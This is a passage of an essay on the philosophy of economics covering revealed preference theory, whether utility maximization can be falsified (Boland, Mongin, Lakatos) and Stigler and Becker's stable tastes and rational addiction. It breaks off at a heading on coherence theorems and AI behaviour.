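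Hausman replies with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. Thoma has to say they made different choices, although an observer would see them do the same thing. Beck objects to the second condition. A feature usually changes someone's choice because the person cares about it, so an economist who looks for such features is in effect collecting information about motives.

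Thoma could answer that someone can discover that a feature matters without knowing why, as a wine merchant might notice that customers avoid the cheapest bottle. But the second condition also revives the charge of vacuity. If an option's features can include the other options on the menu, economists may define every option partly by its menu, and any choices will then fit the theory. Thoma's version of the theory therefore needs a limit on which features count.

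Critics also object that preferences cannot explain choices if they are nothing more than choices, because a choice cannot cause itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. On the alternative view, we can explain many facts by showing that they fit a single pattern. For example, a person's ranking of ten snacks determines what they will pick from each of the 1,013 possible menus of two or more snacks.

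This is a gain, but it doesn't make preferences causes. Suppose someone takes coffee over tea, and would also rather toss a coin for coffee than for tea. If a passer-by bumps their elbow and they pick up the tea instead, they will still want to toss for coffee. Beck uses such cases to argue that one choice does not produce the other, and that something else must produce both. A ranking can summarize the two choices, but an economist who wants to know what would change them has to ask about their common cause.

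### Preferences as real states

Dietrich and List think that economists should treat preferences and beliefs as physicists treat electrons, as real things that nobody observes directly. They separate the claim that choices are the only evidence from the claim that preferences are nothing but choices. An economist could accept the restriction on evidence and still believe in mental states, just as archaeologists study broken pots to learn about the people who used them. Dietrich and List reject the restriction too, because sciences often find new kinds of evidence. Their main argument is:

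1. The best theories of economic decisions attribute to people something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, researchers accept that whatever their best theories require is real, unless they have reason to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So economists should accept, at least provisionally, that preferences and beliefs are real.

The exception in the second step weakens this argument considerably. Most people who face enough varied budgets fail GARP, which gives us reason to doubt that they have the orderings the theory attributes to them. Dietrich and List can say that the theory simplifies real mental states, as a model of a planet simplifies the planet. Even a perfect fit may mislead, though, because simple habits such as splitting the budget equally can produce one.

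Dietrich and List make a stronger case with a variation on Sen's polite guest. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple if the large one is gone. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, trying to win the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples and their surroundings. All three explanations fit these choices, but they would lead us to expect different answers if we asked the guest, and perhaps different behaviour in other situations.

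Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that behaviour in other situations is also choice data. For instance, a guest who wants approval might take the large apple when nobody is watching. The views differ only when two explanations predict the same choices in every situation. An economist who only wants to predict choices can then ignore the difference between the explanations, but ignoring it may seriously mislead one who wants to judge welfare. Sen's first boy would have taken the small apple whether he was sympathetic or merely polite, but he was worse off with it only if he was polite.

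Economists can treat preferences as mental states without studying neurons. Dietrich and List define preferences by their role in motivating action, which very different brain processes could play. Guala went further in 2019 and argued that preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, rather than choices or states of mind. A disposition can exist without being triggered, as sugar is soluble even when dry, and its cause can vary. A committee's preferences may come from its voting rules and a rat's from its nervous system. This would explain how economists can apply the same theory to committees, rats and shoppers. Hausman accepts the point and limits his own account to human preferences.

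In another of Guala's examples, Tony and Vince both refuse to help pay for a Christmas fair. Tony would contribute if he expected his neighbours to, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. They make the same choice with different dispositions, and Beck notes that Tony's regret when the fair is cancelled is evidence of this difference, even if no one has yet seen him contribute.

Guala's position is close to those on both sides. Like Guala, Clarke and Thoma talk about what people would choose, but they do not treat preferences as the causes of those choices. Hausman argues that, at least in people, a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is already a mental preference. In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) doubts that economists need an explicit definition of preference.

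### What each view claims and what could test it

The definition of preference affects what "agents maximize utility" says about the world, and which observations economists can use to test it:

| View | What "agents maximize utility" claims | Evidence allowed besides choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Choices fit an ordering | None |
| Clarke | Actual and hypothetical choices fit an ordering | Anything that helps to predict choices |
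| Thoma | Choices fit an ordering once the options match people's beliefs | Evidence of what people believe about their options |
| Sen | Choices are consistent, if preference means choice; people pursue their own welfare, if it means welfare | What people say about their motives |
| Hausman | People's beliefs and their rankings of outcomes determine what they choose | What people say, and evidence of their beliefs |
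| Dietrich and List | Real mental states play the roles of preferences and beliefs | Verbal reports, psychological and brain data, sometimes introspection |
| Guala | Agents have dispositions to choose that depend on their beliefs | Evidence of beliefs and of what causes the dispositions |

These differences matter most when people learn something new. Suppose Margaret has always taken strawberry ice cream over coffee, and then reads that strawberry ice cream has given people *E. coli*. Her past choices of ice cream suggest that she will take strawberry again. Hausman can predict that she will switch, because she prefers being healthy and now believes that strawberry could make her ill. Thoma can say that possibly contaminated strawberry is a new option, but Margaret has never chosen between that and coffee. To predict the switch, an economist has to know that she cares about her health,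 and could learn this from her other choices or by asking her.

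## Whether maximization is an unfalsifiable core of economics

Some economists use the maximization hypothesis as a framework for making testable claims, rather than as a claim to be tested itself. When a prediction fails, they blame something other than the hypothesis. Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that criticizing the hypothesis was futile because nobody could ever refute it. His argument from the hypothesis's logical form fails, but his account of how economists use it is harder to dismiss.

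### Boland's argument

Boland was answering economists who thought they could show that people do not maximize. George Shackle had argued that maximizing is impossible because nobody can have all the knowledge it requires. Harvey Leibenstein and Herbert Simon had argued that people often don't do it, and Simon thought they settle for an option that is good enough. Boland (1992), in *Principles of economics*, replies to Shackle that consumers need only believe they have found the best option, and may be wrong. The reply to Simon and Leibenstein is an argument about logic:

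1. One counterexample refutes a claim about all cases, but no number of examples proves it if there are infinitely many cases.
2. One example proves a claim that something exists, but no search refutes it if there are infinitely many places to look.
3. The maximization hypothesis combines the two: "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize." Nobody can verify it, because nobody can check every decision-maker.
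4. A critic who claims to have found someone who maximizes nothing must rule out everything that the person might be maximizing. That means refuting a claim that something exists, which the second step says nobody can do.
5. So nobody can verify or refute the hypothesis.

Boland calls the maximization hypothesis metaphysical rather than tautological. A tautology such as "I am here or I am not here" is true whatever "I" and "here" mean, but we can imagine a person who maximizes nothing. Boland means that economists have put the hypothesis beyond question for the purposes of their research. Their task is to show how some puzzling fact could result from maximization, so dropping the assumption would mean abandoning the task. On this account, whether a statement is metaphysical depends on how researchers use it, so the same statement could be an open question for someone else.

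Boland, in *Positive Economics as Optimistic Conventionalism*, gives another reason why refutations might fail. To test the idea that people buy less of a good when its price rises, an economist has to make it more specific, perhaps by assuming that the quantity sold is Q = a + bP, where P is the price, and then that b is −4.2. If the prediction fails, the assumed straight line or the number may be wrong rather than the original idea. Boland argues that refuting a theory would therefore mean refuting every model economists could build from it, and there are infinitely many.

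This objection is a good one against tests that assume a particular utility function, but a GARP test does not assume one. Purchases that fail GARP contradict every utility function that satisfies local nonsatiation, so the economist does not have to test them one at a time.

### What "something" means

Bruce Caldwell published a comment on Boland's article in 1983. He agreed that the hypothesis is irrefutable, but for a different reason, which Dasgupta and colleagues describe. Caldwell thought that if an economist claimed people maximize "glitch", and nobody knew what glitch was, nobody could test the claim. He thought the same problem arises when economists don't specify what people maximize. Boland published a reply, *Appraisal vs criticism in economics*, the same year.

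Dasgupta and colleagues answer that the claim that Croft always takes the snack with the most glitch can be refuted even if nobody knows what glitch is. Suppose each snack contains a fixed amount of glitch and no two snacks contain the same amount. If Croft's choices between pairs of snacks form a cycle that includes Jaffa Cakes, the claim implies that Jaffa Cakes contain more glitch than themselves, which is impossible. The claim becomes irrefutable only if the amount of glitch in a snack can change from one choice to the next.

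Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, makes a similar point by completing Boland's sentence. Consumer theory claims that for every consumer there is a continuous utility function that represents the consumer's preferences. This has the form that Boland thought irrefutable. But suppose a consumer strictly prefers a to b, likes b at least as much as c, and likes c at least as much as a. A utility function V would have to satisfy

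V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a),

which is impossible. A cycle of three choices therefore refutes the claim for this consumer, and so refutes the claim about all consumers. Mongin accepts that no finite number of observations can refute continuity, but the rest of the claim is open to refutation.

Some claims of this form really are irrefutable. One of Mongin's examples is that for every metal there is an acid that will dissolve it. If a metal survives a thousand acids, the next one might still dissolve it. Simon had suggested that the difference lies in what the claim says exists. An acid is something we can observe, whereas a utility function is a theoretical quantity. Mongin finds this helpful but shows that it is not enough, using two claims about a pair of measured quantities, x and y:

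- There is a number k such that y = kx in every observation.
- For every observation, there is a number k such that y = kx.

Suppose we test the equation y = kx with two observations. In the first, x is 1 and y is 2, and in the second, x is 2 and y is 5. If k must be the same in both, the data refute the equation, because k would have to equal both 2 and 2.5. If k can differ between observations, the equation fits these data and any other data in which x is never zero.

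The same distinction settles much of the dispute about maximization. "There is something they maximize" could mean that one utility function accounts for all of a consumer's choices, or only that some utility function accounts for each choice, possibly a different one for each. Choices can refute the first claim but not the second.

Mongin also shows how to remove the troublesome words "there is" from the claim about consumers. Instead of saying that each consumer has some utility function, we can give the functions a name. Let U(c, x) be the utility of bundle x to consumer c. The claim then becomes:

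for all c, x and y, U(c, x) ≥ U(c, y) exactly when c regards x as at least as good as y.

This is an ordinary claim about all cases, so one consumer with a cycle contradicts it. Logicians call the original claim second-order because it says that a function exists, and the new one first-order because its variables stand only for individual things, here consumers and bundles. Bohnert proved in 1967 that anything that follows from one version also follows from the other, as long as it doesn't mention the new name U.

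Naming the function does not make an irrefutable claim refutable. If every observation may have its own k, we can name the numbers k₁, k₂ and so on, but the claim still does not restrict how one observation relates to another. The translation only makes it easier to see whether the claim already had refutable consequences.

Boland accepts part of this in a note to *Principles of economics*. He writes that the problem is that the statement is incomplete, and that specifying the function being maximized, for instance by requiring transitivity, may make it refutable. This is a large concession, because economists normally use the completed version. Mongin adds that maximizing makes no sense for someone with cyclic preferences, so even the incomplete version seems to need transitivity.

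Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, argue that Boland was wrong to treat the hypothesis as a claim of this form, and that Mongin was wrong to call it falsifiable when treated that way. They are also unconvinced by Boland's defence of a metaphysical core.

### Testing two claims at once

Dasgupta and colleagues agree with Mongin that the form of the hypothesis does not make it irrefutable, as their example about air pollutants and baldness shows. But they still think nobody can refute it by watching people choose, because an observer cannot see what a person regards as the options.

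Suppose a restaurant always offers beef stew and rice salad, and a customer takes the stew on cold days and the salad on hot ones. An observer who ignores the weather sees the customer choosing different things from the same menu, which means that, on this description, the customer has no choice function. If the observer instead treats each dish in each kind of weather as a separate option, there are four options and the choices don't conflict. The customer ranks stew above salad in cold weather and salad above stew in hot weather.

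If a customer appears to violate WARP, there are three possibilities:

- The observer has described the options as the customer sees them, and the customer is inconsistent.
- The observer has described them wrongly, and the customer is consistent.
- The observer has described them wrongly, but the customer is inconsistent anyway.

The choices alone do not show which is true. An observer can be equally wrong about someone whose choices look consistent. Suppose another customer ignores the weather but happens to take stew on a cold day and salad on a hot one. An observer who lists four options will find no inconsistency, even though the customer saw the two menus as the same and chose differently from them.

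Caldwell had also argued that tests of revealed preference examine two things at once, but his two were maximization and the assumption that tastes and information stay the same. On his view, a customer whose tastes changed might violate WARP while still maximizing. For Dasgupta and colleagues, the only uncertainty is whether the observer has described the options correctly. If so, they count any violation against maximization, whatever caused it.

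Games make the description harder still, because players choose strategies but care about outcomes. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example that we can retell with two players, Ann and Ben. Ann chooses a row, Ben chooses a column, and each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

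Ben expects Ann not to play Bottom, because Middle is at least as good for her whatever he does. He therefore plays Right. Ann expects this, so she plays Top and gets 2. Without Middle, Ben has a reason to play Centre, which gives him 10 if Ann plays Bottom. Ann expects Centre, so she plays Bottom and gets 1.

Ann picks Top from all three strategies but Bottom when only Top and Bottom are available, which violates condition alpha. Yet she wants the highest payoff both times. Removing Middle changes what Ben would do, and therefore her payoff from Top. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that game theory, a large part of modern economics, does not require people to choose consistently among the options they actually choose between. An observer who recorded only Ann's strategies would wrongly conclude that she was not maximizing.

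### Whether the difficulty is special to economics

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Dasgupta and colleagues present their argument as an example of this problem. If they are right, the maximization hypothesis is irrefutable only in the sense that every scientific hypothesis is.

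There is still a difference of degree. A chemist who suspects a dirty flask can wash it and repeat the experiment. It is harder to check what a customer regards as an option, because the best evidence is often the choices that the economist is trying to explain.

But economists can check particular descriptions. Suppose the observer suggests that the weather matters, then watches the customer on ten more cold days and ten more hot ones. The customer takes stew on exactly the ten cold days. If the choices had nothing to do with the weather, the chance of ten days of stew falling on exactly those days would be 1 in 184,756. The suggestion about the weather could easily have failed this test, unlike the excuse that something always differs between two days, which fits any pattern of meals.

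Dasgupta and colleagues are right that nobody can test infinitely many descriptions, but an economist can test each one that a defender of maximization proposes. A defender who won't propose one has given no reason to believe that the customer is consistent.

Experiments help because they leave fewer features of the situation free to change. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that an observer who controlled every conceivable feature, and knew it, could refute the hypothesis, but they doubt that anyone could design such an experiment. Hodgson's point that the surroundings always change between two choices raises a similar doubt.

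This sets the standard too high. The planets are never in the same positions for two chemistry experiments either, and chemists usually ignore the difference. An experimenter needs to control the conditions that are likely to matter and can randomize many of the others. Sippel's subjects, for example, made all ten of their choices in one visit, but someone might still attribute their inconsistencies to the order in which they saw the budgets. An experimenter could test that explanation by showing different people the budgets in different orders. No experiment can make a refutation logically conclusive, but a good one leaves defenders of the theory only with explanations that someone can test.

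### The hard core and the protective belt

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists are often right to protect their central assumptions. He said a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its researchers agree not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when predictions fail.

Astronomy shows how this can succeed or fail. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it.

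Both proposals protected Newton's laws in the same way, but only Neptune existed. Lakatos called a programme progressive if changes to its protective belt lead to new predictions and some of these turn out to be true. He called it degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after they happen.

Spiro Latsis applied these ideas to economics in the 1970s. His hard core for neoclassical economics included the assumption that decision-makers choose the best alternative in their situation, and he judged the neoclassical theory of the firm to be degenerating. E. Roy Weintraub later proposed a hard core for general equilibrium theory, which studies how all markets interact. This hard core included the assumption that agents have preferences and optimize subject to constraints, and Weintraub considered the programme progressive.

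Boland, in *Contemporary Methodology vs Popper's Philosophy of Science*, is sceptical of histories that present economics as a sequence of improving models. A later model is not necessarily better, and economists change their minds about what counts as a contribution. For example, many economists hailed Samuelson's 1938 theory as a breakthrough before it proved equivalent to ordinal utility theory. Lakatos's test demands more than a list of models, because a change must have predicted something new to pass.

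Adding the weather to the customer's options is progressive by this test if it predicts later meals. A more important case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but real players often turn down small ones. Hodgson concludes that experiments have refuted the claim that people maximize their own monetary payoffs. The experiments leave open the claim that people maximize utility, because a defender can say that the players also care about fairness.

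Whether this defence is progressive depends on what else it predicts. If people value money for others as well as for themselves, they should respond consistently when the price of giving changes. Andreoni and Miller tested this in an experiment on sharing money, and most subjects' choices satisfied GARP. This result, which could have turned out differently, supports the idea that people have stable preferences about sharing.

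Hodgson also notes that behaviour in ultimatum games varies a good deal between cultures. An economist who attributes a taste for fairness to each society after seeing how its members play has only restated the results. Attributing this taste would be more useful if the economist could predict how a society's members would play from other facts about the society.

Boland cares most about whether economists will say what would convince them that the core had failed. He expects them to give up maximization only when a rival model fits the data better, not because of a general argument that the assumption is unrealistic.

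Some partial rivals already exist. The limited-attention model that fitted most of the inconsistent knitters on Ravelry keeps the fixed ranking but drops the assumption that people choose the best option on the menu, so economists can give up part of the core and keep the rest.

### A theory that fits all behaviour

Hodgson objects that utility maximization can fit any behaviour and so cannot explain why people did one thing rather than another. The theory that aliens have programmed us all would fit any behaviour just as well. Hodgson thinks that a real explanation must identify a cause, such as a feature of human psychology or of the institutions people live under. He does accept some untestable principles that science relies on, such as the principle that every event has a cause.

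According to Hodgson, critics have often chosen the wrong argument. In the 1970s, some of them cited the behaviour of peasants in poor countries to show that peasants were not rational. The defenders of rational choice seemed to win, because they could always adjust the theory to fit the behaviour. Hodgson thinks both sides should have debated how much the theory explained about peasants.

However, one of Hodgson's examples shows that the theory does not always fit so easily. People in experiments sometimes choose a certain $10 over a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. This choice conflicts with maximizing expected money but not with maximizing expected utility, because a person may dislike risk. Hodgson treats this as a sign that no evidence can count against the theory.

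But any utility function that explains the choice also predicts other choices. Suppose the person's utility is the square root of the amount won. The $10 then has a utility of about 3.16, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63, which is also the utility of 40 cents for certain. The person should prefer the gamble to 30 cents, and prefer 50 cents to the gamble. If the person chooses the gamble over 50 cents, this utility function is wrong. The economist can try another function, but it must fit all the choices so far, and for some sets of choices no such function exists.

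Hodgson's argument that the theory fits everything therefore applies only to economists who change the utility function after every answer. The complaint about causes also applies to those who keep the same function. An economist who knew that someone's utility was the square root of their winnings could predict which gambles they would accept, but would still not know why they disliked risk so much.

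## Stable and identical preferences as the source of content

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists assume that tastes don't change and are much the same in everyone, which would stop economists from rewriting someone's utility function after every surprise. Every difference in behaviour must then come from differences in prices or incomes, including the value of people's time and skills. The Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which most people take to mean that an argument must stop when it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker instead compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

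Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove directly that preferences are stable and identical, and ask economists to judge the hypothesis by whether it produces more useful results than the alternative. They call it trivial, because it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible, but also demanding, because economists who accept it can't leave hard problems to psychologists.

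Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* makes the obvious objection that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say their tastes had changed. But the fixed tastes in Stigler and Becker's theory are not tastes for ice cream or anything else in a shop.

### Enjoyment as something people produce

In the usual theory, utility depends on the goods people buy. In Stigler and Becker's theory, it depends on "commodities" that households produce for themselves, such as the enjoyment of music:

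U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ depends on goods, time and skill.

Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a shadow price, the cost to the household of producing one more unit. Suppose an hour of leisure costs someone 12 in lost wages. If a beginner gets 2 units of enjoyment from an hour of music, the shadow price is 6 per unit. If years of listening raise this to 4 units an hour, the price falls to 3. Alfred Marshall had explained a growing love of good music as a change in the listener's character or tastes. Stigler and Becker explain it by the fall in the shadow price of enjoyment, with the listener's tastes unchanged.

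Heroin works the other way round, because past use reduces the euphoria that a dose produces and so raises its price. Whether people spend more time on music, or take more heroin, depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount people want responds to the price. Suppose experience doubles the enjoyment from an hour of music and halves the euphoria from a dose of heroin. If the elasticity is constant, the amounts change as follows:

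| Elasticity | Musical enjoyment | Hours of music | Euphoria | Heroin used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 1.4 |

Heroin use grows with experience only if demand for euphoria is inelastic (an elasticity below 1). Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes the addiction, the reverse of the usual account.

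The full price also includes effects on the future. An hour of music today makes later hours more enjoyable, which lowers its price, while a dose of heroin makes later doses less effective, which raises its price. These effects matter less as people get older, because they have fewer years left to benefit or suffer.

### What prices predict that changing tastes do not

Stigler and Becker's theory makes more specific predictions than the explanation that people's tastes changed, which fits any behaviour. When a country's economy changes permanently, for example, the theory implies that young people will adapt more than old people with the same tastes, because the young have longer to benefit from learning new skills. If the change is temporary, learning new skills may not be worthwhile for anyone, and most people would keep their old habits.

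These predictions are plausible, but people had noticed long before 1977 that the young adapt faster. The theory's predictions about advertising are riskier. In standard theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising, because customers know that its product is the same as everyone else's. For Stigler and Becker, advertising makes customers believe, rightly or wrongly, that they get more out of the product. A jewellery maker might compete with sellers of furs and large cars to provide prestige. The stronger this competition, the more the firm can gain by advertising, because it can provide more prestige without driving down its price. Stigler and Becker concede in a footnote that this may not hold if competition also makes it harder for a firm to set its product apart.

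### When nobody can observe the skill

Skill is harder to observe than a price. Suppose the first good that Varian's shopper buys is recorded music, and the shopper becomes twice as good at enjoying it between the two trips. Buying (1, 2) on the first trip then provides 1 unit of enjoyment and 2 units of the other good, while buying (2, 1) on the second provides 4 and 1. At the first trip's prices, the second combination would have cost 4 + 2 = 6, and the shopper had only 5. The contradiction disappears although the shopper's tastes have not changed. Any improvement in skill of more than 50% would have removed it.

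The same method works for any finite record in which the shopper always buys some music. Economists can assume that the shopper's skill grows so fast that each purchase provides more enjoyment than the shopper could have afforded on any earlier trip. The purchases then cannot fail GARP, just as they cannot when budgets never cross. If economists can choose the skills after seeing the purchases, fixed tastes rule out no more than dated tastes do.

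Stigler and Becker contrast the "endless degrees of freedom" of changing tastes with prices, which must obey the law of demand. But the law of demand is no help if the only evidence that enjoyment became cheaper is that people consumed more of it. The theory needs a rule for how people acquire skills. Stigler and Becker make musical skill depend on past listening and education, so two people who have had the same amount of each should be equally skilled.

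An economist could also look for independent evidence of skill. The chapter *Demand* describes an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened mainly to popular music. We would expect this if training makes difficult music easier to enjoy. But people who already loved music may have been more likely to take it up, in which case a difference in tastes would explain the result.

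### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave a more exact rule. A person's stock of past consumption, S, grows with current consumption c and fades at a rate δ, so it changes at the rate c − δS. The person knows this and plans ahead. A good is addictive for someone if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

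(σ + 2δ)a > b,

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, a is how much past use adds to the value of using more now, and b is how quickly the harm from each further unit of past use increases. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

A strong addiction creates a threshold stock. People below it drift towards giving up, and people above it drift towards heavy use. A temporary shock, such as fighting in a war, can push someone over the threshold and leave them addicted after the shock has passed. The model also implies that people give up strong addictions abruptly.

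A rational addict, unlike someone who ignores the future, should smoke less today on learning that cigarettes will be more expensive next year, because smoking now makes it harder to cut down later. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, call this response to future prices the model's key empirical prediction. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested it and found that lower past and future prices tended to go with more smoking now. The long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response, which also fits the model.

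But Becker and Murphy had to loosen the original assumptions. If only past consumption matters, teenagers who have never smoked should all have a stock of zero. They therefore let events such as divorce, unemployment and peer pressure add to the stock directly. Economists can test the effects of these events if they record them, but if they infer the events from people's drinking, they can produce whatever stock would fit the theory.

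Becker and Murphy also let people discount the future at different rates, which is a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker had held that the assumption of stable preferences, applied consistently, leaves no room for discounting. Becker and Murphy suggest that people who don't discount may still seem impatient if they have few years left to live. That would make old people look more impatient than young people, other things being equal. But *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka 1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly. These groups probably differ from others in other ways too, but the result is easier to explain if people differ in patience.

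### Addicted to milk

The usual test for rational addiction estimates an equation in which consumption of a good this year depends on the good's price and on consumption last year and next year. Economists treat a positive effect of next year's consumption as a sign that people plan ahead. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the test to milk, eggs and oranges, and found that people appeared to be rationally addicted to them. In their Canadian data, milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

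Next year's milk drinking can appear to affect this year's even if nobody plans ahead, because milk drinking changes slowly. Suppose each year's departure from the average is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random change. The best estimate of this year's departure, based on those of the years before and after, gives each of them a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5.

Economists try to avoid this by using prices to isolate the part of past and future consumption that doesn't depend on the drift. But Auld and Grootendorst's simulations show that false positives remain likely if consumption changes slowly, or if demand causes even a little of the variation in prices.

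Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, replaced next year's consumption in the equation with next year's price, and tested the same Canadian data again:

| Good | Estimated effect of next year's price | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only cigarettes pass this test, which supports the theory better than the original test could. But the estimate for milk is too imprecise to show that milk drinkers ignore future prices. Dragone and Raggi also accept an effect in either direction as evidence of planning, since people may stock up before a price rise. Someone with stable habits who stocks up could therefore pass without being addicted.

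The cigarette result suggests that smokers look ahead, but it doesn't show that their preferences are stable. Becker and Murphy considered the objection that they had only redescribed changing tastes. They replied that their addict follows a single consistent plan, whereas in rival theories different selves fight for control, and one might join Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain another. But Gruber and Koszegi later showed that people with self-control problems can also respond to announced tax rises. Dragone and Raggi explain that the two kinds of smoker behave so similarly that no sharp test of this sort can tell them apart.

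### How much tastes for tobacco changed

Economists can also let tastes change and measure the smallest change that would explain what people bought. Varian's shopper contradicts the choice made on the first trip by buying (2, 1) on the second, when the first good costs 2. The contradiction disappears if the shopper treated the first good as costing less than 1 on the second trip, because (1, 2) would then have been the more expensive bundle. The smallest change that explains the purchases is therefore a rise in the shopper's taste for the first good worth just over 1 per unit.

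Adams and colleagues made this kind of calculation for British smokers who were 25 to 35 years old in 1980, following their purchases to 2000 and grouping them by education and by how heavily they smoked. Tobacco became much more expensive over the period, but price alone could not explain any group's purchases. Among light and moderate smokers, the tastes of the more educated shifted further away from tobacco. Among heavy smokers, the difference between education groups was not statistically significant, and the tastes of those who also drank heavily hardly changed.

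A varying taste for tobacco can explain almost any purchases, so only the size and pattern of the changes in taste are informative. If health information caused these changes, for example, they should be larger among people who learned more about the risks. Adams and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this but did not test it formally. Because the survey covered different households each year, the researchers also had to assume that changing tastes and prices did not alter people's ranking from lightest to heaviest smoker within each education group.

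Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34% after 11 years. In their model, smokers' tastes stayed the same, but they learned that the full price of a cigarette included damage to their health. Adams and colleagues instead call the effect of such information a change in taste, but add that it works like a tax. Purchases alone can't show which description is right. Under either description, an economist needs evidence of what smokers believed to explain the decline without inventing a cause afterwards.

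### Whole markets

Economists often know only a market's total purchases, which may look inconsistent even if each person's choices are consistent. Suppose Varian's bundles, (1, 2) and (2, 1), are the combined purchases of two people. One buys only the first good and has 1 to spend on the first trip and 4 on the second. The other buys only the second good and has 4 to spend on the first trip and 1 on the second. Each has stable tastes, but together they buy what Varian's inconsistent shopper bought.

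In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result. They studied markets in which people trade goods they already own. A market's excess demand is the amount of each good that people want at given prices, minus the amount they have. If everyone maximizes utility, excess demand has three properties:

- It changes continuously with prices.
- It stays the same if all prices double.
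- Its total value at the going prices is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

According to the theorem, any function with these properties is the excess demand of some group of utility maximizers, as long as no price is too close to zero. The group needs no more people than there are goods. Maximization therefore implies almost nothing about how a market's total demand responds to prices, even though it restricts each person's demand.

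In 1986 Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that assuming identical tastes does not further restrict how market demand responds to prices, even if everyone owns goods in the same proportions and differs only in how much they own. People with the same preferences can buy quite different things with 100 than with 200, so rich and poor may respond to prices like people with different tastes.

Identical tastes restrict total purchases if they are also homothetic. Everyone then buys goods in the same proportions, whatever their income, and the market behaves like one large consumer whose purchases must satisfy GARP. Total purchases of (1, 2) and then (2, 1) at Varian's prices would refute the combined assumptions.

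Another way to recover some content is to collect more data. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that prices, total quantities and each person's income can contradict utility maximization, even if nobody records who bought what. Suppose Varian's shopper trades with one other person:

| Period | Prices | Total available | Shopper's income | Other person's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
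| First | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 5 | 4 |
| Second | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 |

In the first period, the shopper can buy at most one unit of the first good because only one is available. Any such bundle that spends the full 5 would have cost at most 4 at the second period's prices. The same holds with the periods swapped, so the shopper violates GARP however the two people divided the goods.

This conclusion depends on knowing the incomes. If the shopper's income could have been 1 in the first period and 8 in the second, and the other person's 8 and then 1, both people could have been consistent. Brown and Matzkin's general method treats each person's purchases as unknowns in the Afriat inequalities, requires those purchases to add up to the totals, and uses algebra to find what this implies for the data.

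### Whether people are alike enough

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1986 that the assumption of rationality is weak on its own, and that much of its apparent force comes from additional assumptions, particularly that people are alike. He thought it dangerous to assume that people are alike, because trade depends on differences between them. This is a good objection to models that replace a whole economy with a single typical consumer. It is weaker against Stigler and Becker, because people with the same tastes can still trade if they own different goods or have different skills.

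Tyler Cowen criticized Stigler and Becker's position in a 1989 article, *Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?* They had claimed that assuming differences in taste had never illuminated any significant behaviour, but an unexplained difference in skill is no more illuminating. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their theory attributes this to different experiences or abilities, but it can't predict who will become addicted to which unless an economist can measure these beforehand.

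## Coherence theorems and the claim that they leave AI behaviour unconstrained

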